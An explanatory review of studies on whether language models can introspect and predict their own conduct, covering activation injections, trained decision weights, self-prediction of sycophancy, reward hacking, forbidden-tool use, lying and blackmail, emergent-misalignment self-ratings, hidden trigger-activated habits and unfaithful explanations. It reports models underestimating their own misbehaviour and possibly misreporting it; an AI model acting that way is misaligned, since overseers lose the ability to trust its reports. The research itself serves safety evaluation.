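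Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed a thought before it had mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

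But in Lindsey's test, injections were the only unusual events. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations.

| Trial | A model that detects injections reports | A model that detects anything unusual reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no injection | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ordinary prompt, injection | An injection | An injection |
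| Strange prompt, no injection | Nothing | An injection |

Only the last row separates the two explanations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the first two kinds of trial, but they also often reported an injection after a strange prompt. When Singh and colleagues let them choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, Llama performed near chance, mostly choosing "injection", and Qwen mostly chose "neither". Gemma-3-27B also failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

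Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter their activations. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could correctly copy a sentence and also name a concept injected while they read it, so they could partly separate the injected concept from the text. His main result still shows that something inside the model, rather than the wording of the prompt, sometimes changes its report, though it doesn't show that the model recognises an injection as an injection.

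Naming the concept may not require more than noticing that something is odd, because an injection also makes a model more likely to say the word. A model could say yes because its state is unusual, then name the concept whose word it is already most likely to produce.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) separates the two by measuring how often an injection leads models to name the concept even when nobody asks about their thoughts. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections with no false reports, but it named the concept in only 3.3% of trials when asked about its thoughts, compared with 8.7% when not asked. Of the models that could do this comparison task, only Gemma-3-27B named the concept more often when asked. It falsely reported an injection in 3 of the 972 trials without one.

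#### Finding the altered sentence

In some newer tests, the model has to identify which part of a text the researchers tampered with, so saying yes to everything doesn't help. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its activations for one of them, and asked which it was. When they made a strong alteration at the start of the network, the model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 37.7% when they made the alteration a few layers later.

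A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt scored 99.1%. A probe scored 98.3% early in training, when the model itself was still guessing, and 37.2% before any training, when the network's weights were random. An alteration of this kind therefore leaves an obvious trace that the network carries forward automatically. Reporting that trace is a real achievement, but it is much easier than explaining how one reached a decision.

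A model may also fail to report a trace of interference. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer in every trial when asked whether anything had changed, so its answers carried no information about whether something had. But its stated confidence was lower when the researchers had interfered, and it distinguished those trials from the others with an AUC of 0.647.

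*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives a more favourable account. It identifies one set of components that affects whether a model reports an alteration, and another that affects which position it names. When the researchers switched off the first set, supplying the position wasn't enough to make the model report it. They argue that the model processes information about its state before reporting it, rather than turning an impulse directly into words.

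### Random decision weights

Injection tests keep the text constant but put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) blocked cues in the input while asking about something more ordinary, the reasons behind a choice.

They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five respects, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, a program drew five random weights between −100 and 100. If x_i is a flat's value for feature i on a common scale and w_i is Macbeth's weight for it, he prefers the flat with the higher total

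w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then gave the models new choices and used the models' answers to work out which weights they were applying. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one, so the models could not get the answer from common sense or the wording of the question.

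| Correlation with the weights the trained model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights reported by the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights reported by the same model without this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The second row confirms that the answer wasn't in the prompt. Training the models on the correct weights for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

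It also improved reports about new characters, whose preferences the models had to supply themselves, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Those figures are harder to interpret because common sense can again make the reports more accurate. The general assumption that most people like natural light could lead a model both to choose bright flats and to report a high weight for light.

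Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. Training on the choices might instead have disposed them to state the matching weights without examining how they choose. The models without this training had also never seen the characters' choices. Another model that had seen them might have worked out the weights just as well, much as the researchers did with a simple regression. The result therefore rules out cues in the question but doesn't establish privileged access.

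Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, followed the same kind of training step by step in Qwen3-32B. After 1,000 steps, the weights behind the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the characters' weights, but only at 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore learn to choose well long before it can report the weights behind its choices accurately. The smaller Qwen3 models never learned to report the random weights accurately, although their choices were nearly as good.

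The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside the network. They made 32 pairs of models in which both models chose equally well but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, they scored how much each part of the newly trained components contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning an exact match. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

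This is evidence that accurate reports tend to draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. The two groups overlap, so the measure can't show whether a single model's reports do. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right weights through a process unrelated to how it chooses.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes hundreds of models trained to report simple internal signals, such as the activation of a single neuron. With ordinary training, the reports often relied on something that was only correlated with the signal. For example, if a neuron is usually active when the text is in French, a model can learn to report a high value whenever it reads French, without any access to the neuron.

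The remedy was to change the signal directly during training and reward the model for reporting the new value. If the researchers switch the neuron off while the text stays in French, the model can no longer infer the right answer from the language. Models trained this way were also more accurate at reporting unaltered signals, especially on data unlike their training data.

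## Whether models can predict their own conduct

Developers often care less about a model's next answer than about how often it will do something, such as give in to a user who wrongly insists that it made a mistake. Measuring that rate takes many trials, which are expensive for AI agents that work through long tasks. Asking the model to predict the rate would be much cheaper. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested whether such predictions are accurate.

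### Nine tests of conduct

Blandfort and Pawar measured models' conduct on nine evaluations. Their study lists twelve models, but three of them appear twice because the researchers ran them with and without reasoning.

| Evaluation | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | How often a model drops a correct answer when the user disagrees |
| Reward hacking | How often it picks a wrong answer that earns more points |
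| Capability | How often it answers exam questions correctly |
| DiscrimEval | How much an applicant's age, race or sex changes its decisions on loans, jobs and so on |
| PropensityBench | How often it uses a forbidden tool under growing pressure |
| τ² policy | How often, as an airline's agent, it makes a change that the airline's rules forbid |
| τ² transfer | How often it passes the same customers to a human agent |
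| MASK | How often it lies under pressure |
| Agentic misalignment | How often it resorts to blackmail, leaks secrets or lets someone die in a staged scenario |

In each evaluation, the researchers measured a separate rate for each of several types of situation, called *conditions*. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject. The model answers 20 questions in the subject, and after each correct answer the user insists that another option is right. The rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons.

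The model then predicts its rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. Suppose a model gives in on 10% of maths questions, 30% of law questions and 50% of ethics questions. Predictions of 0%, 20% and 40% would get a perfect score of 1, because they match the pattern across subjects even though each is 10 points too low. Predicting 0% for every subject would score zero.

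Even a perfect predictor would usually score less than 1, because the measured rates contain random error. If a model's true rate is 30%, a sample of 20 questions will typically miss it by about 10 points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a *noise ceiling* for each model on each evaluation, the highest correlation that someone who knew the true rates could expect. They repeatedly simulated pairs of measurements and calculated how well the two agreed, which is called their reliability. Then

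ceiling = √reliability.

A reliability of 0.64 limits the score to 0.8, so a score of 0.24 would be 30% of the maximum. The researchers left out results with a reliability below 0.5.

They also estimated how much each model could have known about itself in particular. If r is the correlation between its rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the ceiling, the share of its conduct that the other models don't explain is

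1 − (r/c)².

This share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models mostly do poorly on the same subjects, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. Both figures are upper limits, since a model might have stable quirks it could never report.

### Asking about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar varied what the predictor knew and whom the question was about.

| Information available | Who makes the prediction, and about whom | Average correlation with the model's conduct |
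|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | An outside model, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
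| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured conduct | Nobody; the researchers take the average | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking models about themselves did not. With the exact items, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 was not significant, so the general question was at least about as good.

Averaging several models' answers removes some of the random error in each one, which makes the score of 0.35 less striking. In a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar checked each model's answers against its own conduct and then against each of the other models' conduct. The average correlation was 0.27 for a model's own conduct and 0.25 for the other models' conduct. If the models had known much about themselves, their answers should have fitted their own conduct clearly better. The last row shows how much of a model's conduct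 is common to all of them. It isn't a standard that self-predictions have to meet, because calculating it requires testing the other models in the same conditions.

In a test of sycophancy, for example, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would change a correct answer in a particular exam subject if a user disagreed. It predicted 0% for every subject, so its answers couldn't show in which subjects it was more likely to give in. It also predicted 0% for a capable AI assistant. When Llama saw the exact questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its conduct. The average rate at which other models gave in had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's conduct, and can be calculated without asking Llama anything.

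The predictions may still have reflected a little self-knowledge. After the researchers adjusted for the other models' conduct, predictions from the exact items had a correlation of 0.12 with a model's own conduct (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). But that correlation could also reflect general knowledge that the other models' average did not capture.

Models may also predict performance on a question by trying it themselves and reporting how they did, even when asked about another model. When the researchers asked models how another, named model would do on exam questions, the predictions fitted the predicting model's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21).

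### The flattering shift

Asking a model about itself also changed the rates it predicted. On the six evaluations where a high rate is bad, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models that saw only the description predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves.

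The table shows the average error in percentage points for some predictions made from a description. A negative number means the prediction was lower than the model's measured rate.

| Evaluation | Question about the model itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 |
| MASK | −34 | −19 |
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Capability | −8 | −15 |

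A more flattering answer can be more accurate. On reward hacking, the models were nearly right about their own average rate, while their answers about AI agents in general were far above the models' actual rate. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

On PropensityBench, every model predicted that it would never use the forbidden tool. GPT-5.5 was right, since it never used the tool in the test conditions. But models that did use the tool made the same prediction, so GPT-5.5's correct prediction is not evidence of self-knowledge. The correlation score leaves out cases like GPT-5.5's because a correlation can't be calculated when the rate of use is always zero.

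The models might have had accurate information about their rates but not reported it. To test this, the researchers used a survey technique in which the model reports only how many actions on a list it would take. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive action gives an estimate of how often the model would take that action, without asking about it directly. For six smaller models on four evaluations, these estimates did not correlate with the models' actual conduct.

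Models did better when asked which of two situations would make them more likely to act, with a correlation of 0.22 across all the models. Spelling out the behaviour could make them deny it more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average predicted rate of reward hacking fell from 75% to 0% once the question included an explanation that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points. Blandfort and Pawar say they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

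### Larger models

The researchers compared the six smaller models with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the four evaluations that need only a short text exchange. The larger models' self-reports had correlations only 0.02 higher (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), which is no detectable gain but doesn't rule one out. Across all twelve entries, those with higher exam accuracy tended to describe themselves somewhat better, though this could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12).

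Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 expected results before scoring the final test. Nine held, one held partly and three failed, including a stronger claim that model size makes no meaningful difference. When the researchers gave the larger models the exact items, those models' predictions matched smaller models' conduct about as well as their own.

The study has other limits. The evaluations are public, and models may behave differently if they recognise a test. For long tasks with tools, the models received only the opening situation, so their predictions may have failed because the rest of the task was hard to foresee. Each correlation is based on only 7 to 33 conditions.

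### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models describe themselves poorly because ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-description. They therefore trained four models, each on records of its own answers to questions about attitudes and behaviour. Each training example showed several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer "yes". The correct reply was the model's measured rate, such as 83.

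But training on these records can change how the model answers. If a model learns to report a rate of 83 while its actual rate falls to 70, its report is accurate for the model before training, but not after. Measuring the new rate and retraining the model to report it could change the rate again.

The researchers tested the trained models on 40 categories of question left out of the training. For each category, they measured how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when that required answering "yes" than when it required answering "no". The first three columns of figures show how well the models predicted this difference.

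| Model | Before training | After training, compared with its new conduct | After training, compared with its old conduct | Average change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Qwen's predictions fitted its old conduct better than its new conduct. Gemma's conduct hardly changed, so the same description fitted both old and new. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama's predictions also partly describe its old conduct, but their figures show that the predictions fitted its new conduct better. All four models did learn to predict this difference better.

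A trained model can also become easier to predict because it behaves more like other models. On DiscrimEval, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports rose by 0.41 after training, but the correlation for predictions based only on other models' conduct also rose, by 0.12. The remaining 0.29 might be self-knowledge. This substantial gain didn't carry over to other evaluations, and on sycophancy Gemma's self-reports got worse.

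The researchers also tried the kind of training that Binder and colleagues used, in which a model learns to predict features of its next response. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reported rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, but haven't tested, that a model reading a prompt already has information about the answer it will give, while it may not represent its rate over hundreds of different situations when processing a single prompt.

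### Habits added by training

Models can do much better at describing a strong, newly trained habit. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a habit, such as choosing risky bets, without naming it, and the models could then name it. In an example quoted by Lindsey, a model was asked about its predisposition when choosing between lotteries and answered "Risk-seeking".

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models and measured the share of answers that described the trained habit.

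| Trained habit | Example of a question | Answers that described the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky bets | Which do you prefer, risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% |
| Getting the user to say a secret word | What word do you want the user to say? | 72% for "ring", 68% for "spring" |

The researchers produced similar self-descriptions by adding a single fixed pattern to the activations of an untrained model. Lindsey treats an earlier result of this kind as evidence that the descriptions come partly from an introspective mechanism. A simpler explanation is that the pattern makes the model more likely to say the related word, here "risk", as an injected concept does. The pattern for risky bets also had little effect on descriptions of insecure code, which is evidence against models having a single general ability to examine their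 own habits.

Researchers could decide between these explanations by asking the same model whether AI assistants in general prefer risk. If the answer is yes, the model's answer about itself isn't specifically self-knowledge.

Training a model on wrong trivia answers or insecure code can make it harmful in unrelated conversations. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did this to three sizes of GPT-4.1, then tried to reverse the damage by training on correct answers or secure code. They measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts and separately asked the models to rate themselves, for example as good or evil.

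Across 15 versions of the models, harmfulness and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79. The table gives averages on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more harmful.

| Latest training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

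After the corrective trivia training, the models' self-ratings improved much more than their conduct, mainly in the two smaller sizes. Someone who relied on the ratings would have thought these models safer than they were.

The trivia results also have a possible explanation other than self-knowledge. A model that has learned to give wrong answers might call itself evil because "good" is the expected answer. The code results are harder to explain this way.

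*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) seems to conflict with these findings. Models' descriptions of their own traits had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behaviour. For example, models that called themselves wordy didn't reliably write more words. People and an AI judge agreed moderately well on how the models behaved (0.51), so the models did differ in ways that accurate self-descriptions would have reflected.

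Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after training that changed them drastically. The other study compared 25 existing models, which probably differ in subtler ways that a generic description of an AI assistant would miss.

Self-descriptions are also less reliable when a habit appears only after a rare trigger. A model might reply in French whenever a prompt contains a particular code, yet describe itself as an ordinary helpful assistant. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained a separate add-on for each model they examined. Each add-on keeps the activity associated with the model's special training present while the model answers questions about itself. With these add-ons, the models reported all seven hidden habits tested. With an earlier add-on, which developers train once and reuse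 on many models, the models failed to report some of the habits and reported others they didn't have.

The new add-on needs the data used to train the habit, so an auditor could often find the habit by reading the data. Kutsyk and Zieliński report that the add-on also revealed broader harmful behaviour that wasn't obvious from the data.

### Stated preferences

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on the preferences they state. The researchers asked five models to choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients, and used the choices to rank all 72. They then compared this ranking with the models' conduct in separate conversations.

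| Conduct | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to choose | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Refusing to give this advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients in all five models (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to earn a donation | Two models slightly more accurate for preferred recipients, one slightly less, two no clear difference |
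| Completing longer tasks with tools to earn a donation | No significant difference |

The first result mainly shows that the models are consistent, because asking which recipient a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one a user should support. It also lacks a baseline prediction made without consulting the model, which Blandfort and Pawar consider essential. If most models favour the same recipients, one model's preferences might predict another's advice nearly as well as the other model's own preferences do.

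The last result is weak evidence that preferences have no effect on longer tasks, because it covers only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small difference. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task has a donation attached, how long models persist does depend on who receives the money.

Models' answers to direct questions can also be poor predictors of their choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used such answers to predict what models would do in the final round of several games, when they no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions still differed from the outcomes, most consistently in how much money the models won for themselves.

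### Explanations that help others predict

A model that can't predict its own conduct may still explain a decision in a way that helps someone else predict its next decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a second patient who differed from the first in at most two respects, first without the explanation and then with it.

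The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered. If A is the predictors' accuracy,

gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without).

If accuracy rises from 75% to 83%, the gain is 0.08 / 0.25, or 32%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

A model's own explanations helped only slightly more than those of unrelated models that had given the same answer. Average gains for the five model families ranged from 30% to 36% with their own explanations and from 28% to 33% with the others, so the other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. This result is closer to Blandfort and Pawar's than the two papers' titles suggest, since both found that the benefit came mostly from general knowledge, with at most a small advantage for the model itself.

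The tasks also differed. The predictors in the explanation study already knew what the model had decided in a very similar case, whereas Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked models for rates without showing them any of their own decisions. A useful explanation of one diagnosis therefore doesn't imply that the model could predict how often it would lie or break a rule.

Explanations can also mislead. For the ten models with published figures, in about 6% to 15% of cases all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.
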